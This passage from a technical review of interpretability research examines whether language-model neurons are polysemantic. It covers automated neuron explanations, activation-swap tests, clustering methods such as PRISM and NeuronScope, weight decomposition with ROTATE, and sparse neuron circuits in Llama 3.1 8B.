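Huang, Geiger and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) that each score is based on only ten excerpts, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The explanation would probably get a perfect score despite being half wrong. More generally, EleutherAI argues that random text is a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad.

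An explanation can also be too narrow and still score well. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. If it is active on one token in 10,000, five random excerpts of 64 tokens have only about a 3% chance of containing anything that activates it. If the excerpts that most activate it all mention Socrates, "mentions of Socrates" could score close to 1. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron, such as the citation neuron in layer 5, is monosemantic.

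### Testing the best explanations on chosen inputs

Huang and colleagues tested the most successful explanations more strictly. About 1,700 neurons had scores of at least 0.8, and they picked 300 of these at random. Their observational test treats an explanation E as the name of a set of words and phrases, and checks the claim that

a(q) > 0 if and only if q belongs to E

for every input q in the test set, where a(q) is the neuron's activation on q. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the test set could include the four years and unrelated strings such as "pizza" and "$5.75".

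For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. Huang and colleagues also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether that text fit the explanation. They then checked the results by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous cases.

The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the inputs that activated them fitted the explanations. Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, respectively, because they treat the explanation as a predictor of the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues used the terms the other way round, since they treated the neuron as a detector of a property. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. Among these 300 neurons, a higher simulation score didn't go with a higher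 F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

The 50% figure is probably harsh, because the test counts any activation above zero. A faint response to an unrelated word counts as much as a strong response to the right one. Even the Arabic feature in the one-layer model was unreliable when barely active. But faint activations can't explain why the neurons so often failed to fire on text that fitted the explanation.

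Ambiguous wording also makes some explanations hard to test. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which is just as hard to test.

Huang and colleagues also tried using a linear probe on several neurons at once to predict whether an input fitted an explanation. They compared neurons with similar explanations to neurons chosen at random.

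| Number of neurons | F1, similar explanations | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Choosing neurons by their explanations gives little advantage when 16 neurons are used. Many neurons seem to carry information about a typical concept, including ones whose explanations don't mention it.

### What the explanations left out

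The most useful evidence about polysemanticity comes from inputs that activated a neuron but didn't fit its explanation. Huang and colleagues read these inputs for 100 explanations and found at least six cases where the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the explanation described. GPT-4 had explained one of these neurons as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The team wrote matching sentences in which the pandemic had a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy, or a charity received "paltry" or "considerable" donations. The neuron's activations were distributed similarly for both kinds of word. It probably responds to how large or important something is, a single feature that GPT-4 described too narrowly.

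A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". It tended not to fire on days of the week that didn't follow "on". "On Monday" and "on Facebook" have little meaning in common but share a grammatical pattern, so one rule might cover much of the neuron's behaviour. The rule would still have to specify which words after "on" activate the neuron, since "on" can precede almost any noun.

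In most of the errors, however, the neurons fired on text that formed a coherent concept with no apparent connection to the explanation. This is what we would expect of polysemantic neurons, and it occurred among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had explained best. It is evidence only about activations, though, and Huang and colleagues didn't test whether each neuron's second concept affected the model's predictions.

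### Swapping a neuron's activation

Huang and colleagues use an intervention to test whether a neuron carries the concept named in its explanation. They choose a task whose answer depends on that concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They run the model on a second prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation. Then they run the first prompt again with the recorded activation in place of the original one. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now output 2001 instead of 2024. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the output changes as predicted.

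They chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names, which together appeared in about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations. The neurons with these explanations were therefore not limited to the best-explained ones. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts, all of which GPT-2 XL could already answer correctly.

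For each task, the researchers swapped between 1% and 100% of a layer's neurons at once. They chose the neurons by GPT-4's score for a relevant explanation, by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test prompts, or at random. On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones. They beat random neurons only for numbers, and even there they did much worse than neurons chosen by activation.

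Swapping every neuron in the first layer had a strong effect. The 1,280 neurons that best tracked the concept, a fifth of the layer, accounted for about 80% of that effect. In middle and later layers, the team had to swap neurons in several consecutive layers to see an effect. They found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

The test behind this last result counts only complete changes of answer, so it can miss neurons with smaller effects. Suppose "2024" leads "2001" by 5 logits, ten neurons carry the year, and swapping any one of them reduces the lead by 1. No single swap changes the answer, because "2024" still leads by 4, but swapping six neurons together does. Each of the ten would have an accuracy of zero when tested alone, even though each affects the logits. The "an" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are an actual case of neurons sharing an effect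 this way.

A swap can also fail because the task doesn't depend on what the neuron does. A neuron that detects numbers might help the model format tables but not convert miles. OpenAI made a similar point about a neuron that fires on full stops, which could signal that a capital letter comes next or help the model count sentences. A failed swap therefore shows that the neuron alone doesn't determine the answer to this task, though it may still contribute.

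The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the explanations. Sharing makes every group of neurons harder to test, but groups chosen by activation still did better than groups chosen by explanation, partly because the activation-based selection used the same prompts as the test. That overlap doesn't explain why groups chosen by explanation did no better than random neurons. This result suggests that GPT-4's explanations were a poor guide to which neurons matter in these tasks.

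None of this determines how many roles a neuron has. A successful swap on a task about years would establish one role without testing the others. Each of the others would need its own task, scored by changes in probability as well as changes in the answer.

### Is "polysemantic" the wrong word?

The writer who described neuron 3024 doubts that GPT-2 XL has many neurons with truly unrelated meanings. The writer rarely found a neuron that combined things as different as aeroplane parts and phrases about repetition. More often, a neuron seemed to respond to many instances of one abstract theme, such as the closing remarks of a sales email or modern fears like 5G conspiracies. On this view, neurons represent basic ideas, which the model combines into more specific concepts. For instance, it might represent "klezmer" by combining traditional music, Jewish culture and the clarinet.

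The writer also argues that whether things seem unrelated depends on our vocabulary. Speakers of a language with separate words for a garden gate and a vehicle gate might think the English word "gate" has two meanings. A neuron could likewise have one meaning that no English word covers.

Even neuron 3024 might fit this view. Shiva's Right Foot suggests that cooking and erotic stories share a theme of physical pleasure, and that the word "cream" connects them. But people are good at finding such connections after the fact. The post *What are polysemantic neurons* proposes a better test for a neuron that fires on cats and cars. If the shared concept is supposed to be sleekness, the neuron should also fire on other sleek things. For neuron 3024, the possible explanations make different predictions:

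| Text | Theme of pleasure | The word "cream" | Cooking and erotic stories as separate roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hot bath and silk sheets | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Antiseptic cream on a grazed knee | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Instructions for boiling rice | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

A control like the random sentences in the BERT study would also help. If blinded judges found a convincing theme as often when the cooking examples were mixed with examples from an unrelated neuron as they did in the neuron's own examples, the theme of pleasure would be weak evidence that the neuron represents a single concept.

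The examples from Huang and colleagues support both sides. The neuron for small and large changes fits the objection well, since it looked mixed only because its explanation was too narrow. The "days of the week" neuron may fit it too. But for most of the errors, the researchers saw no connection at all. Pythia's N111, which fires on "prime factors" and on German words for beauty, is even harder to explain as a concept that English has no word for. The writer's survey and the Pythia study could both be right about the neurons they covered, since the survey concentrated on one layer in the middle of GPT-2 XL and relied on examples that activate each neuron strongly, while the Pythia study found its unrelated phrases mainly in early layers.

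## Splitting a neuron's activity into several concepts

Neuron 3815 is in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, the last of the model's 48 layers. OpenAI had listed it as "possibly monosemantic". *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives it several descriptions instead, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles ("a" and "an").

These descriptions may not be separate roles, even though they look quite different. For example, "I spent a week in Rome" contains an indefinite article and a period of time, and reports a personal experience. To judge whether neuron 3815 is polysemantic, we need to know where the descriptions came from.

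### How PRISM describes a neuron

PRISM runs the model on excerpts of up to 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, and averages the neuron's activation over each excerpt. It then takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of these averages, which gives more variety than taking only the highest.

A separate embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the vectors into five clusters. For each cluster, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest average activations, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what the excerpts have in common.

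PRISM measures how varied the five descriptions are by embedding them too and averaging the cosine similarity of every pair. A low average suggests that the neuron is polysemantic.

To check a description, Gemini writes ten new texts that fit it. PRISM compares the neuron's average activation on these with its average activation on 1,000 random texts:

AUC = share of (new text, random text) pairs in which the new text activates the neuron more

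MAD = (mean on new texts − mean on random texts) / standard deviation on random texts

A useless description has an AUC of about 0.5 and a MAD of about 0, while a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

### Five descriptions against one

The PRISM team tested 60 units in each of three models and 59 in a fourth, spread over an early, a middle and a late layer. They compared PRISM with methods that produce one description per unit. For GPT-2 XL they used OpenAI's method, and for the other models they used one that also uses a unit's effect on the output. The table gives the average AUC.

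| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small dictionary features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 dictionary features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The MAD scores for neurons followed the same pattern. In GPT-2 XL they were 2.98 for the best description, 1.24 for the average and 1.19 for OpenAI's. In Llama they were 1.24, 0.09 and 0.70, in the same order. The scores varied greatly from neuron to neuron.

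PRISM's advantage on neurons comes almost entirely from picking the best of five descriptions, which raises the score even when the descriptions are wrong. As a control, the PRISM team gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions written for other neurons. The average AUC was 0.52, but the best of five averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single descriptions. The best of the five real descriptions scored much higher, at 0.85, so at least one of the five is usually related to the neuron.

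If a neuron has several roles, more than one description should be accurate. We can calculate the mean AUC of the four descriptions other than the best one from the best score and the average of all five. In GPT-2 XL it is (5 × 0.65 − 0.85) / 4 = 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the swapped descriptions, so some of the four are informative too. In Llama it is 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Even in GPT-2 XL, two accurate descriptions could describe the same role.

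Llama's descriptions also varied widely, and the five descriptions of one neuron were nearly as unlike one another as descriptions of different neurons. This could mean that Llama's neurons are highly polysemantic, but since most of the descriptions didn't predict activations, Gemini may have failed to find what the texts had in common. Some of its descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons also suggest this. One is a list that includes rope access, locations in Arkansas, probation terms and admission to a nursery school, which is what we'd expect if a cluster had no common theme.

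However, PRISM can recognise when a neuron has only one role. A member of the PRISM team labelled the clusters for six units without seeing Gemini's descriptions. For one unit, nearly all of the human's and Gemini's labels were about units of time, even though k-means had forced the texts into five clusters. For a more mixed GPT-2 XL neuron, both mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but only the human mentioned encryption and only Gemini mentioned recollection. The human's ratings of polysemanticity correlated strongly with PRISM's, but six units is a very small sample.

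The GPT-2 XL neurons in these tests came from layers 0, 20 and 40, so the scores don't measure how accurate the descriptions of neuron 3815 are.

### Grouping texts by what the neuron reads

PRISM clusters excerpts by their overall meaning, even though a neuron may respond to only a few words in each. It could divide the excerpts for a neuron that detects "a" into recipes, travel stories and product reviews. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) instead uses the neuron's own weights to group texts.

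Let h be the vector that enters the MLP block at the token where the neuron is most active, and w the neuron's input weights. The neuron embedding is their elementwise product:

e = h ⊙ w, so that e_k = h_k w_k

The entries of e add up to h · w. Adding the bias and applying the nonlinearity gives the activation, so e shows how much each input coordinate contributed.

Suppose a neuron has weights (2, 2, 0), and two texts produce the following inputs.

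| | Input h | Neuron embedding e | Sum of e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (3, 0, 4) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |
| Text B | (0, 3, 4) | (0, 6, 0) | 6 |

Both texts excite the neuron equally, text A through the first weight and text B through the second. The inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.64, mostly because of a third coordinate that the neuron ignores. The neuron embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0. Foote measures distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity and merges clusters that are at most 0.5 apart. The raw inputs would therefore form one cluster and the neuron embeddings two.

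Foote applied this to every neuron in GPT-2 Small. He ran 10,000 web texts through the model and, for each neuron, kept up to 100 texts on which it reached at least 75% of its highest known activation. One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another neuron's main behaviour had almost 50 times as many examples as its second. Someone who read 20 of that neuron's examples at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing only the main behaviour. K-means with five clusters could also miss the second behaviour, because a small group of texts won't necessarily get its own cluster.

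Multiplying by the weights made the clusters tighter and further apart. The median distance within clusters was 0.21 for neuron embeddings and 0.31 for raw inputs, and the distance between clusters was 0.73 for neuron embeddings and 0.63 for raw inputs. This doesn't establish that the clusters are more meaningful, because the distances for the two methods were measured in different spaces. Foote's impression that neuron embeddings put fewer texts in the wrong cluster is anecdotal.

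Foote argues that using the model's own weights reduces the risk of imposing outside structure. But the clusters also depend on the coordinates in which the model stores h. Rotating the first two coordinates in the example by 45 degrees, in both the inputs and the weights, changes the weights to (2.83, 0, 0) and the inputs to (2.12, −2.12, 4) and (2.12, 2.12, 4). The neuron's response to each text is still 6, but both embeddings are now (6, 0, 0), so the two clusters have become one. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so a model could use either set of coordinates and behave identically. (GPT-2's LayerNorm rules out some rotations, but many remain.) The clusters in GPT-2 Small may still be useful for sorting examples, but their number depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on the neuron.

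### Revising explanations with activations

*NeuronScope* clusters explanations instead of texts. GPT-4o reads examples that strongly activate the neuron, drafts broad explanations, and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". An embedding model turns the conditions into vectors, and the HDBSCAN algorithm groups them. HDBSCAN doesn't need a preset number of clusters and can leave out conditions that don't fit any cluster. The condition nearest the centre of each cluster becomes one of the neuron's explanations.

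Each explanation then goes through up to five rounds of revision. A simulator scores each version, as in OpenAI's method. In each round, GPT-4o receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new candidates, and the best one goes into the next round.

The tests covered four layers in each of three models. The table gives the range across layers.

| Model | Score before revision | Score after revision | Explanations per neuron |
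|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 2.3–2.4 |

Revision raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Some of this gain could come from picking the best of up to 40 candidates on a noisy score, because the paper doesn't mention using a separate set of texts for the final scores. The paper compares the results only with those from the same method before revision. It tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may be more polysemantic than most.

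The published examples raise more doubt about the number of explanations. Neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama has six, all about programming. They include the # that begins a Python comment, the start of a comment line, faulty code and unfinished code. These four overlap heavily. The first draft also included words like "Calculate" and "Compute", but this candidate, the one least like the others, is missing from the final list.

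Neuron 12085 in the same layer has an explanation for the token "Rolla" (a university town in Missouri), one for towns known for an institution or event, and one for towns anywhere in the world. Each category includes the one before it. Neuron 2941 has three clusters, for altered spellings, irregular strings of letters, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants, and all three could be cases of odd spelling. Since a neuron's explanations can be related in these ways, an average of five per neuron in Llama doesn't mean five unrelated roles.

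### Splitting the weights

Avrahamy and colleagues split a neuron without running any text through the model. Their method, ROTATE, uses one of the neuron's weight vectors to give every token a score, calculated in the same way as logit weights. If the vector represents one concept, a few related tokens should stand out and the rest should have scores close to the average. Kurtosis measures this:

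Kurt(z) = mean of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here z is a token's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If one token in 100 scores 1 and the others score 0, the kurtosis is about 95. If half the tokens score 1 and the other half score 0, the kurtosis is −2.

Earlier work had identified neurons that seem to carry a single concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo 7B. High kurtosis is therefore a reasonable clue that a direction carries a single concept, though some directions with high kurtosis may not.

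Starting from a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(z_v)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where z_v holds the token scores for v. The first term rewards scores that stand out, and the rest of the formula keeps v close to w. ROTATE then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels.

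The test covered 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The method finds channels without using any text. To describe each channel, a language model read the channel's top 50 tokens along with matching text from the Pile. It then wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others.

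| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels that passed | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Sparse autoencoder features that passed | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Activating texts matched to the right channel | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |

For the bottom row, a language model chose which of five descriptions best explained an activation, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The channels do better than features from ready-made autoencoders, but between 29% and 54% of the channels failed the sentence test, so 50 channels do not correspond to 50 meanings. The channels are fairly stable across random starting points. In four runs of ROTATE on 50 neurons, matching channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

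In neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the method finds channels for both "negative" and "until" in the gate weights. Gemma's MLP blocks are gated like Llama's, and this neuron's activation is positive on technical text about negation or signs, such as "x + (-y)", and negative on phrases about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817". A negative activation reverses the neuron's output, so this neuron can promote different tokens in the two contexts, which a neuron whose activations are all positive can't do. It promotes "negative", "positive" and dashes when its activation is positive, and "wasn't", "until" and "wait" when it is negative. The two roles are somewhat related, since "wasn't" is itself a negation, but the output suits each of them.

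ROTATE's channels can also be combined into one long description of a neuron. For 150 Llama neurons, a language model judged whether ROTATE's description or one from a leading activation-based method better explained an activating text. It preferred ROTATE's 63–69% of the time for texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. This may be partly because a description that covers many topics is likely to contain something relevant to almost any text. For example, ROTATE's description of neuron 6946 in layer 22 mentions sleep, returning, bursting, hanging and code that filters arrays, while a rival description mentions mainly sleep and common function words. The model preferred ROTATE's description for a snippet of C++ code about host names.

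ROTATE also can't find roles unrelated to particular tokens, such as tracking a token's position or adjusting the model's confidence.

### Prompts made to excite a neuron

Methods that start from activating examples can miss a trigger that is absent from the corpus. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, search for prompts that excite a neuron as much as possible while still reading like natural text. They maximise

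f(t) − λ H(t)

where f(t) is the neuron's activation on prompt t and H(t) is the prompt's average cross-entropy, which is high when the model finds the text unlikely. The search starts from 12 random tokens. In each round it uses gradients to shortlist replacements for single tokens, tries some of them, and keeps the best prompt for each of eight values of λ.

They ran the search once on each of six neurons in Pythia 12B. For neuron 3 in layer 17, the reasonably natural prompt that activated it most strongly was "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or". One such prompt can suggest a trigger, but it gives little evidence of how many roles the neuron has.

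Sixty searches on another neuron, neuron 5 in layer 10, were more informative. It responds to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It also responds to odd combinations such as "ie for example", which would be very hard to find in a corpus. At a given level of naturalness typical of the Pile, the searches found text with activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the top examples from 500 million tokens.

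Almost every prompt that activated the neuron above 5 had to do with examples. Many other prompts also activated it below 5, so looking only at its strongest activations makes it seem more monosemantic than it is. Neuron 1000 in layer 3 is polysemantic even at its highest activations, which come from words for components such as "modules", list numbers such as "1:", and the word "depending".

Thompson and colleagues warn that a search can get stuck. The highest activation for the "example" neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across the 60 runs, so failing to find a second trigger is weak evidence that there isn't one.

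### The number of meanings depends on the method

For Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM returns five descriptions per neuron because it runs k-means with five clusters. NeuronScope returns about five on average, and ROTATE runs 50 searches for each weight vector. These numbers can't all be the number of meanings a neuron has, and the choices behind them are partly arbitrary.

The PRISM team didn't test other numbers of clusters. PRISM's similarity score can compensate when one role has been split into five, as with the neuron for units of time, but not when a cluster mixes two roles or a rare role has no cluster. Foote's distance threshold has a similar effect to the number of clusters, since raising it merges clusters and lowering it divides them.

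The embedding model determines which texts or explanations count as similar. A model that gives more weight to topic would separate a recipe from a travel story, while one that gives more weight to grammar might group them because both contain "a few". PRISM also uses its embedding model to measure how similar the finished descriptions are.

How polysemantic a neuron appears can depend on which language model writes the descriptions. In the PRISM experiments, weaker models wrote poor or generic descriptions. Generic descriptions tend to resemble one another, which would make a neuron look monosemantic. A model that describes the topic of each cluster in detail could make the same neuron look polysemantic.

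It would be useful to repeat the whole procedure with different settings and count only the roles that keep appearing. It would also help to test neuron 3815 on texts that fit only one of its descriptions. If the neuron fires on "a" in an instruction manual but not on personal stories without articles or quantities, the description about personal experiences is probably a by-product of the texts in which the neuron fires.

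### Testing the concepts separately

Ablating a neuron on every text removes all its roles at once. To test one role, a researcher has to intervene on only some texts or change only part of the neuron's weights. The PRISM, NeuronScope and neuron-embedding papers don't report such tests.

Avrahamy and colleagues did test their channels by removing one at a time from the gate weights. For a channel v of length 1, the new weights are

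w′ = w − (w · v) v

They took each neuron's 1,000 strongest examples and assigned each one to the channel that best matched its input x. Removing a channel brought the activation close to zero on that channel's examples and left it almost unchanged on the others. Part of this result follows from how the examples were assigned, because removing a channel's vector v changes the gate's input by (w · v)(v · x), and v · x determined the assignment. But the small effect on the other examples is good evidence that different parts of the weights respond to different inputs.

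They also removed channels from the output weights. To read what a weight vector contains, they scaled it up and inserted it in place of a token in a prompt to repeat words. Removing a channel reduced the share of that channel's tokens in the model's answers by 87–90%. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised that share by 14–24% on average, with a very large spread. The output weights therefore contain separable groups of tokens, but this test doesn't measure how the neuron affects predictions on ordinary text, where it adds all its output channels at once whenever it fires.

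Another way to intervene is to change an activation only when it falls in a certain range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, did this in BERT, a smaller version of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B. They worked with coordinates of each layer's output rather than MLP neurons. For each coordinate and concept, such as business news, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the coordinate's activations, and changed only activations between μ − τσ and μ + τσ, where τ sets the width.

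Suppose a unit's activations average 4 on business news and 1 on sport, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a bell-shaped distribution. With τ = 1, the range from 3 to 5 contains about 68% of the business activations and 2% of the sport ones. An intervention in this range would change few of the sport activations.

In their tests, it reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points compared with masking the whole unit, and by up to 14 points in Llama. Changing fewer activations would reduce the damage in any case, so the result matters only because the intervention still suppressed the target concept. The method works only if the ranges are distinct. Haider and colleagues found limited overlap in the units most strongly tied to a concept, but much more in other units and in GPT-2's early layers. Even one of the clearer units in Llama, number 1525, responded to different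 topics within its range for science and technology news. Texts with activations near the average were about computer chips, while those near the top included texts about subscription plans and a stock exchange listing.

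## Llama 3.1 8B: mixed neurons in sparse circuits

A neuron with several roles can still help explain a model's behaviour on one task if it has a clear role there and few other neurons matter. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the belief that neurons are too mixed for this. They found that about 200 of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account for nearly all of the MLP blocks' effect on a grammar task. They needed about as many units when they used sparse autoencoder features instead. However, some neurons in these circuits respond to quite different things in ordinary text.

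### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for its behaviour on a task. It consists of nodes and the weighted connections between them. Arora and colleagues define a node as one unit (such as a neuron or a dictionary feature) at one token position, so a neuron that matters at two positions counts as two nodes.

To test a circuit, they replace the activation of every node outside it with that node's average over a dataset, and let the rest of the model run as usual. This is mean ablation. They then measure a quantity m, which in the grammar task is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one. Two scores follow:

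faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full comes from the intact model and m_none from the model with every node ablated. For m_circuit, only the circuit's nodes keep their true activations, and for m_rest, only the nodes outside the circuit do. Each is an average over the test sentences. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, because it means the other nodes can't do the task without the circuit.

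Suppose m is 5 in the intact model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If the remaining nodes alone give 1.4, its completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. If the remaining nodes gave 4.2 instead, the faithfulness would still be 0.9 but the completeness would be 0.8, which would mean that the nodes outside the circuit can do the task almost as well as the circuit.

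The attention blocks stay intact when the nodes are MLP neurons, so a faithfulness of 1 means only that the circuit restores what the MLP neurons contribute to m. The circuit need not contain the model's whole mechanism for the task.

### Singular and plural verbs

The task is subject-verb agreement, in four versions. Each example pairs two sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject.

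| Version | Sentence and next word | Changed sentence and next word |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

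For each version, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

Their first finding was that measuring the neurons themselves, before the down-projection (the matrix W_out), gave circuits about 100 times smaller than measuring the MLP block's output, which is the vector after that matrix. Earlier comparisons between neurons and dictionary features had used the block's output to represent the neurons.

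This could happen because a neuron's single activation affects many entries of the output. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and output weights of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) adds (1, −1, 1, 1) to the output, so preserving its effect takes one node before the down-projection and four after it. In Llama, each neuron's output weights have thousands of entries. Arora and colleagues suggest a related reason, that the activations have a privileged basis and the outputs don't. They also found that the importance scores of the activations included more extreme values, so a few neurons could cover more of the total effect.

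The hundredfold difference shows that the earlier baseline put neurons at a disadvantage, but not that each neuron has a single meaning. The same difference would appear if a few highly polysemantic neurons did all the computation for this task.

### How the method finds the neurons

Ablating every neuron at every position separately would take far too many runs of the model. Attribution methods estimate each neuron's importance from gradients instead:

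score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) is the neuron's activation on the original sentence, and v(x′) is its activation on the changed one. The last factor is the rate at which m changes with the activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and m rises by 0.2 per unit of activation, its score is 0.4. The circuit consists of the nodes with the highest scores.

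A gradient taken at a single point can be misleading because the slope of a nonlinear function changes. The standard remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points, each of which requires its own backward pass.

A method called RelP gave better results and needs only one backward pass. It treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a fixed number, the ratio of its output to its input on the current example. For example, SiLU turns 2 into 1.76, so RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.88. RelP also freezes the attention weights and the normalisation scaling factors.

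RelP makes one more correction for Llama's gated neurons, whose activations are the product of two factors. If the factors are 3 and 2, the activation is 6. Multiplying each factor by the activation's gradient with respect to it gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, for a total credit of 12. RelP halves both products so that the credit adds up to the actual activation. These approximations only help to choose the neurons, and the faithfulness and completeness scores come from the unmodified model.

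With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. RelP closed the gap, and about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect scores on both measures. The neurons also did well when the method used the original sentences without the changed ones. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neuron activations again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and remained competitive with the features.

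The connections are less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Small circuits can also share many of their neurons. If a model performed 10,000 unrelated computations and each used 200 of its 458,752 neurons, the average neuron would take part in about 4.4 of them. Finding out whether this happens requires examining the same neurons in other contexts.

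### What the autoencoders measured

The competing features came from Llama Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders. The test used autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. None of them decomposed the neuron activations themselves, unlike the autoencoders Bricken and colleagues used in the one-layer model.

The closest comparison is therefore between neurons before the down-projection and features after it. This is reasonable for someone choosing between neurons and ready-made features, because an MLP block affects later layers only through its output. But it can't show whether neurons are as good as features of the same activations. An autoencoder trained before the down-projection might give even smaller circuits. It might also give larger ones, because it would have to reconstruct activity that the down-projection discards.

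Circuit sizes in the two bases are not quite comparable either. An autoencoder leaves part of its input unreconstructed, and the agreement test allows this error to be a node in the circuit. The error is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than one neuron's activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which traces feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B, computes the error on the original input and holds it fixed, so that adding the autoencoders doesn't change the model's output. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example had nonzero scores in that study, while the model has 239,616 MLP neurons. It is easier to find a few hundred important units when most candidates have a score of zero.

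Neurons require no extra training, leave no reconstruction error, and avoid the splitting and absorption that complicate dictionary features. Arora and colleagues reasonably ask researchers to compare new dictionary methods against a baseline of neurons measured before the down-projection.

### From Dallas to Austin

They next looked at individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model, on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already used cross-layer transcoders to trace how one of their own models answers this question. These transcoders are separately trained networks that approximate MLP blocks with sparse features.

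RelP gave 257 neurons high scores on the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues hand-picked 23 whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups. Six neurons concern capitals, six concern states, two concern Dallas and two concern Texas. Four more promote saying a capital, and three promote saying "Austin". These groups match the ones Anthropic's researchers found.

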